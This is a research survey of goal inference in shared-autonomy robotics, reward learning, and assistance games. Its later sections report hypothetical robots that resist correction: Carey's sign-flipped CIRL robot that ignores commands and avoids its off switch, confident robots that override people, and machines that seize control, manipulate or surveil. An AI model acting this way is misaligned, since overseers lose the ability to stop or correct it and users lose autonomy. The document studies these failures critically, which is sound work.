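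When the robot is far from any object, it moves towards all of them, weighting each by its probability of being the goal. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, the movements towards them cancel and the robot leaves the choice to the person.

Ten people with experience in robotics used hindsight optimisation and blending to grasp one of three objects. Both systems used the same inference, so any difference came from how the robot acted on it. People were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joystick less. But they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, though this preference was not statistically significant. One said they didn't like feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". Some participants let the robot do most of the work, while others kept pushing against it.

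The advantage was clearer in a harder task, in which 22 people steered a fork to one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two directions at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. With blending, the robot gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, and none for 69% of the time overall. With hindsight optimisation, the whole task took 18.5 seconds. The slowest part was turning the fork to point down. Every bite required the same turn, so the robot could do it without knowing which bite the person wanted.

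The blending system waited so long partly because it measured confidence by the distance to the nearest target, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's study. A version that used the posterior might have started helping sooner.

People also speared the bite they wanted more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or unassisted control. They felt less in control with it than with either alternative, but this time they ranked it above blending. Perhaps people mind losing control less when the robot takes over the tedious part. A fully automatic system was even faster, but it chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. With hindsight optimisation, if the camera misjudged where the food was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

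This trade-off is common. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* cites earlier work in which more automation made people more successful and efficient but weakened their sense that their actions were their own. Showing people the inferred goal may help. In user studies with *Legible Shared Autonomy*, people understood the robot's inference better and steered with less effort. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) cautions that motion alone may not reveal the inferred goal, and compares visual signals with speech and other sounds.

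Javdani and colleagues also tested a robot with its own task. A person tied ribbons round four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two couldn't work on the same box at once. The robot therefore only had to avoid the person's box. If the posterior probabilities that the person is going for each box are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, no box reaches 50%, but the robot can start on either of the last two with a 90% chance of staying out of the way.

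For this task, better use of the posterior made the work smoother but not faster. The rival system waited until one box reached 50% probability, then committed to a different box and stopped tracking the person. The robot's hand was within 8 cm of the person's 0.44% of the time under that system, and never under hindsight optimisation. But hindsight optimisation took longer, 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6, because the robot moved more slowly. A robot that ignored the person and stamped the boxes in a random order took 58.6 seconds, although people spent more time waiting for it.

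### Training the inference and the help together

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train a neural network to set how much the robot helps. Their system, BRACE, uses the blending formula, but the robot's share of control depends on the whole posterior, the current situation and nearby obstacles.

The inference starts from a standard Boltzmann-rational model, in which a command's value depends mostly on how directly it points towards the goal. The researchers fitted this model to 1,968 cursor trajectories with known goals and adjusted its probabilities to improve calibration. On 194 other trajectories, the model's top-ranked goal was correct 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters.

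The next stage trains the inference and the help together, by trial and error with simulated users. The system is rewarded for progress and correct inference and penalized for collisions and unnecessary help. If a posterior leads to bad help, training changes the inference as well as the amount of help. Farhadi and colleagues argue that joint training is necessary because the controller can help at the wrong moments even when the posterior is well calibrated.

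One term of the reward is the logarithm of the true goal's posterior, which favours accurate probabilities. But two other terms are multiplied by the highest posterior, whichever goal it belongs to, so the system could increase its reward by becoming overconfident.

Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor to targets among obstacles, producing 4,320 trajectories. The comparison included two earlier systems, DQN and IDA. DQN learns to help by trial and error without explicitly inferring a goal, and IDA steps in only when it estimates that its own action is better than the person's. In another condition, people set the level of help themselves.

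| Condition | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| Person sets the level | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

BRACE's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a trial and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People rated it best overall on questions about ease of use, flexibility and confidence, although a few preferred no help. Farhadi and colleagues think much of the satisfaction came from the display, which showed people the inferred goal and the current level of help. If the other systems had no such display, the ratings don't separate the effect of the help from the effect of explaining it.

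The remaining tests used simulated users. With a two-joint arm and noisy commands, BRACE reached 4.8 goals a minute, compared with 3.7 for IDA and 2.4 without help. In a pick-and-place task with three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. It took 9.8 seconds, compared with 12.3 for DQN and 14.7 for IDA, and had the fewest collisions.

All these results depend on the automatic controller that supplies the help, which the researchers describe as an oracle giving perfect paths. If the controller always headed for the true goal, more help could never have taken anyone to the wrong one, and the tests would understate the harm of acting too early.

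Other comparisons, which were not part of the human study, test the joint training:

| Version | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference fixed after its first training | 81.5% | 4.13 s |
| Joint training from scratch | 90.7% | 3.49 s |
| First training, then joint training | 94.9% | 3.08 s |

When Farhadi and colleagues replaced the posterior with equal probabilities for all goals, the time rose from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds, so the inference contributes. In a maze with 15 goals, BRACE's advantage over a system that used only the top guess grew with uncertainty. BRACE improved success by 1.1% when the goal was fairly clear, 4.3% when it was very unclear, and 13.1% in scenes with several targets.

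They also prove that the best level of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The proof assumes that extra help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. That assumption is reasonable for a cursor among scattered targets, but it fails when every goal calls for the same action, such as pointing a fork down before a person has chosen which bite to take.

### Does earlier confidence lead to better help?

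*Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks* states the common assumption that a robot should recognise a person's intention as early as possible so that it can start helping in time. This is plausible, but the studies above support it only indirectly.

Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment comes closest to a test, because it kept the rules for helping the same and varied whether the robot had the right goal from the start. Having the right goal saved 30 seconds. But the comparison was with a robot that had the wrong goal, so the experiment shows the harm of being wrong rather than the benefit of becoming sure sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa also had a better inference method, which used the whole movement and identified the goal for a larger share of each trajectory, but they applied it only afterwards, to recordings. Since help changes how people move, the method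 may not work as well when it guides a robot.

In Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, both systems used the same inference, and the improvement came from helping before the robot was confident. BRACE's comparison of fixed and jointly trained inference is more relevant to the question, but the published accuracies of 74.6%, 91.2% and 98.7% were measured before the joint training. They therefore don't show whether joint training made the true goal's posterior rise earlier or later, or mainly taught the controller to use that posterior better.

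Research on goal inference often doesn't include a helper that acts on the result. *Geometrically-Aware Goal Inference* (Pompetzki, Le and colleagues, 2025) addresses a mistake that could easily mislead such a helper. If a counter stands between a person and a shelf, the person may have to walk away from the shelf at first, and an observer that measures straight-line distance will treat this as evidence against the true goal. Grid methods can already plan round walls, but this is harder in continuous space.

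Pompetzki and colleagues' method uses a motion planner to generate several obstacle-avoiding paths from the start through the current position to each goal. It scores each path's smoothness and the distance remaining, then updates the probability of each goal, limiting how much the probabilities can change at once. In a demonstration with three goals, the method first favoured a wrong goal but settled on the right one as the simulated agent approached it. The obstacles misled a method that assumed straight paths. Pompetzki and colleagues call this a conceptual demonstration, and it involved no human users and gave the agent no help.

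How much a helper could gain from earlier confidence also depends on the task. Knowing the goal from the start wouldn't improve the wheelchair's first four moves, because up is already a best move for both goals. If the two goals lay in opposite directions, the chair couldn't usefully move until it had some evidence of the person's goal, so getting that evidence earlier would let it start helping sooner.

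## What does an inferred goal tell a machine about a person's values?

To help its user, a wheelchair only has to infer where they are going. Many designers want machines to learn what people care about as well, so that the machines can also help in situations nobody has demonstrated. An observer who has watched someone walk down the street can be 99% sure that they are going to the pharmacy and still know little about what they care about. The person may want medicine, be running an errand for a neighbour they dislike, or just want some air. They may even be going there by mistake, because their prescription is at a different pharmacy.

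The gap matters even for the walker in Elhadad and colleagues' example, who always goes to the grocery store through the park. The researchers describe this habit as both a preference and a bias. A recogniser needs only a record of the walker's usual route to infer that they are going to the store, but to suggest a better route it would need information about whether they enjoy the park or have never tried the other way.

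### One goal, many reward functions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they suggested choosing the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives. This rule lets a machine choose one reward function, but there's no particular reason to expect that function to be the person's real one.

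Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain tied when the observer has unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, two kinds of change to the reward function make no difference to behaviour. One is called *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

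Here s′ is the situation that follows action a, γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's, and Φ assigns any number to each situation, as long as it is zero once the walk is over. Suppose Φ is 5 in the park and 0 everywhere else, and γ is close to 1. The new reward function adds about 5 for entering the park and subtracts about 5 for leaving it. Everyone who walks in also walks out, so these amounts cancel and no route becomes more attractive. An observer therefore can't tell whether the walker's reward includes them.

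The other change involves chance. Suppose the pharmacy has a certain medicine in stock half the time. One customer gains 10 from getting it and loses 2 from a wasted trip. Another enjoys the outing and gains 4 either way. The trip is worth 4 on average to both, so they make it equally often, and we couldn't tell them apart even by watching them for years.

If a shortage cuts the chance of finding the medicine to 10%, the trip is worth −0.8 to the first customer and still 4 to the second. A machine that confused their reward functions would send the first customer on a trip not worth making or discourage the second, who wants to go. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the consequences of an action change, a reward function that fitted all the old behaviour perfectly can imply anything about the value of that action. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the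 outcome. If rewards can depend only on the situation and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the reward function can no longer distinguish wanting the medicine from wanting the walk.

A person who always chooses the best route reveals less about their values than one who sometimes makes mistakes. If someone always takes the shorter of two routes, we learn only that they prefer it. If they take it 73% of the time and β is known to be 1, we can infer that they value it 1 unit more than the longer route.

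The ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to choose the best actions in the same surroundings, because the same actions are best under all the reward functions that remain tied. Observing the person in different surroundings can also reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for people who choose with a certain kind of randomness, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can resolve it. An observer could tell the two customers apart by watching them before and during the shortage.

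Another solution is to consider fewer reward functions. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) allow only rewards for reaching a particular state, so inferring the reward is the same problem as inferring the goal. They prove that their method identifies the demonstrator's goal correctly because it accounts for how hard each goal is to reach, as the Z terms do in the whole-path formula. In simulated control tasks, their method imitated single demonstrations better than earlier methods, even when the task wasn't defined by a goal.

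This works well for copying what someone did, but Wantlin and colleagues note that the method is limited by the states its designers define. If the states record only location, the machine can infer "at the pharmacy" but not "has the medicine", let alone "has looked after a neighbour".

### The person who walks past the gym

So far the observer has known how people's desires lead to their actions. Someone who walks past a gym every evening on the way home may not want to exercise, or may want to very much but put it off every time.

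Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their biases. They show that any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. All five of these combinations predict that the person will walk past the gym:

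| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does whatever is best | Going home is better than exercising |
| Puts off anything tiring | Exercising is better than going home |
| Ignores the reward function | Zero for everything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |

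More evenings of observation don't help. Suppose the person walks past nine times out of ten. Let v be how much more they value exercising than going home, and let b be how much they exaggerate the effort when they reach the door. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = b − v = 2.2

This fits someone who dislikes the gym and exaggerates nothing (v = −2.2, b = 0) as well as it fits someone who values exercise and exaggerates the effort a lot (v = 3, b = 5.2). Observing another thousand evenings would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but wouldn't separate v from b. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell described, because observing the person in many other environments may not resolve it either.

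Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any planner and reward function that together fit the person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than a plain description of that behaviour. The last three rows of the table add almost nothing to such a description, so they are among the simplest explanations, although nobody would accept them as accounts of what the person wants.

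A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to state how strong each bias is, and people's biases are messy. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic planner and reward function must contain many such details that behaviour alone doesn't settle. They offer this as a conjecture, since proving it would require a formal definition of "realistic".

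Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, so does the pair made by reversing both. The reversed planner seeks low reward in the same way the first seeks high reward, and the reversed reward function has every sign flipped. Describing the reversed pair takes only a couple of extra minus signs, so a machine can't use simplicity to determine even whether the person likes exercise or hates it.

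Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that, whatever a machine does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, so we can infer little from it about how badly a machine would do with ordinary people.

### Can assumptions or speech break the tie?

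People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

Most of the methods in the earlier sections already rely on an assumption about how people's actions relate to their values. The Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities if both β and the values change sign, so an observer who takes β to be positive assumes that people tend to move towards what they want rather than away from it, which few people would dispute.

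The gym example needs a more specific assumption. One is that people don't exaggerate effort when they choose a week ahead. If the person books next week's class 95% of the time when the gym offers it, then v is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, and b must be 5.1. This breaks the tie in favor of the explanation that the person wants to exercise and keeps giving in to tiredness.

A different assumption reverses the conclusion. Perhaps people book classes because they like to think of themselves as sporty, and only find out what they want when they reach the door. Then the evening choice reflects their real preference, v is −2.2, and the bookings are the mistake. Both readings fit every booking and every missed class. Most people would favor one reading, and they might well be right, but their view wouldn't come from the data.

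Asking the person provides a different kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that, in theory, if a person compared every possible pair of short pieces of behaviour an unlimited number of times, with Boltzmann-style errors, their answers would determine the reward for everything that can happen. The researchers stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Someone who says they wish they had gone to the gym may mean it, or may be giving the answer they think they ought to give.

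Armstrong and Mindermann list more reasons for caution. The order of questions can change what people report about their own values. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Speech can still help a lot, but an observer that uses it needs a model of how people talk about themselves as well as a model of how they walk.

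A third possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and bets against Bob, who is acting very confident. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same bet, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. This might be possible with a computer program, provided its variables mean what their names suggest, but with a human brain someone would first have to find out what the variables are.

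### What does 99% mean?

A posterior of 99% assumes that the list of candidates and the model of the person are adequate. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that someone values exercise, but there is only an 80% chance that its list and model are adequate. The case where they are adequate contributes 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, to the overall probability. The machine's calculation is uninformative in the other 20% of cases, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

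A wrong list or model can also mislead an observer about goals, but the mistake usually becomes clear when the person arrives. Values have no such endpoint to check against. If the machine concludes that a person wants to exercise and then sees them walk past the gym for another year, its model can attribute all of that to procrastination and may even predict it perfectly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications, but even a model that is right about behaviour can be wrong about values. Researchers can test a method on simulated people whose reward functions they wrote themselves, but this shows only that the method works when people resemble the simulation.

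### Machines that stay unsure

Since a machine can't confirm what people value, some researchers want it to stay uncertain and account for that uncertainty. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalised this as a game between a person and a robot, building on earlier work by Fern and others. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from what the person does.

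In this game, the person can benefit from teaching and the robot from asking questions. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the person acts as if alone, but the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts a proof that doing so is not optimal in this game.

Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person if they want it and −10 if they don't, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that they want it. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the person lets it go ahead only when they want the action, the average is 6.

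The robot has less reason to wait for the person as it becomes more confident, because people make mistakes too. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and the robot assigns probability p to the goal it inferred, then waiting is worth 10p − 1 and acting is worth 20p − 10, so acting is better once p exceeds 90%. A steep confidence curve, which researchers usually want, would make the robot reach that threshold sooner. This benefits the person if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the robot overrides them when they most need to stop it.

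*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a severe example of this failure. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the risky action at either 2 or +54. The faulty robot is uncertain which case it is in, and its prior over the two cases is correct, but it values the risky action above the safe one in both, so nothing the person says can change its choice.

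In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the action is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers make the robot shut down whenever it is told to, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action first, then ordering a shutdown if the robot disobeys. But if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, the average becomes negative again.

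Carey made up these numbers, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures would be. But the example shows that being uncertain isn't enough, because the true reward function also has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey concludes that it would be safer to rely on one small part of the program that engineers can check than on a prior over everything people might want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach, proving that a small, fixed set of utilities is enough to make a machine accept correction in a one-round off-switch game, even when the person and the machine see different things.

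### Recent work on assistance games

Assistance games were long mainly of theoretical interest because solving them takes too much computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. But the games remained tiny. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used about ten possible reward functions or fewer, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A set that large is far less likely to omit the person's true goal, though designers still have to decide what kinds of goal it includes.

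*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that the two players repeat many times, in which the person's preference can differ from round to round. It measures how well the players do together and proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally in one version of the game.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found that a robot's confidence in the true goal can hit a ceiling, however rational the person is. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one can place it in either position, so they choose the side half the time. If b is the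 prior of the wide shape, its posterior after a block at the side is

b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 20% on the wide shape, the posterior is 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever the prior is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it.

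Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes the person is choosing their move to inform it. A person who wants the tall shape does best to place their block on top, since this rules out the wide one. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and its posterior for that shape rises to 100% whatever the prior was. The researchers prove that this gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

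They also argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its assumption about them is wrong. That is true for people who want the wide shape, but not for those who want the tall one. Suppose people don't signal and one in five wants the wide shape, as the prior implies. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects signals gets every wide shape right but misreads half of the people who want the tall shape, so it is right only 60% of the time. People who knew about the signals could get what they wanted every time, so the robot that expects them is better only if people learn how it works.

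### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

All of this work assumes that what a person cares about can be written as a reward function or a ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and coauthors dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. For example, one person may collect a relative's medicine out of love, and another out of duty and with some resentment. Both prefer going to not going, perhaps equally strongly, but it would be odd to say that they have the same values.

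They also argue that some values can't be measured on a single scale, and that a theory of rational choice doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. They would rather have machines follow standards that suit the machine's role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

Some researchers on assistance games have tried to address the problem of the single scale. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who make errors and have options they can't compare. A person who can't rank visiting a friend against finishing a job will still do one of them, and a machine that assumes a complete ranking will wrongly infer that they value that one more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for also allowing values that no amount of something else can outweigh. In its basic version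 of the game, though, the person and the robot both know the statistical pattern of the person's errors. That pattern is much of what Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour.

Even with agreed standards, a robot in a pharmacy would still have to infer which customer wants help and with what. But it could get by without a theory of what each customer ultimately values. It could follow a rule such as "don't hand over a prescription without checking the name" without inferring anyone's reward function. The difficulty would then be deciding who sets the standards and what to do when standards conflict.

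### Overriding people and watching them

A machine that separates what people want from what they do has a reason to interfere. If it infers that a person walking past a gym wants to exercise, the best way to serve that wish may be to stop them from going home. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. They add that explaining what is wrong with this would require ideas such as self-determination, which their mathematics doesn't yet include.

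A machine can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that all behaviour reflects what people want. It can then change what people do and conclude that they wanted to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they love the products.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* was written partly to help machines recognise that a person who fails to reach a goal may still want it. It warns that even helpful uses could reduce people's autonomy, and that people should agree to the help before they receive it. Shared control preserves some autonomy because the person can resist the machine's help, but only when they notice it.

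They are more worried about surveillance and manipulation. They expect governments, militaries and the security industry to adopt mature versions of this technology, and single out systems that look for "suspicious intent", which could add to the policing of groups that are already over-policed. Several methods in earlier sections include security examples, such as inferring which gate an airport passenger is heading for. Knowing that someone is going to a pharmacy, a clinic or a place of worship can also reveal things they would rather keep private, even if the machine never learns why they went.

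When a goal is rare, a system that looks for it is likely to accuse people falsely. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 intends harm, and a system flags 99% of those passengers and 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 passengers, it will flag about 100 who are innocent and one who intends harm. With the right prior, the posterior probability that a flagged passenger intends harm is about 1%. A system that gave "harmful" and "harmless" equal priors, as many methods in this field do with their candidate goals, would report 99%.
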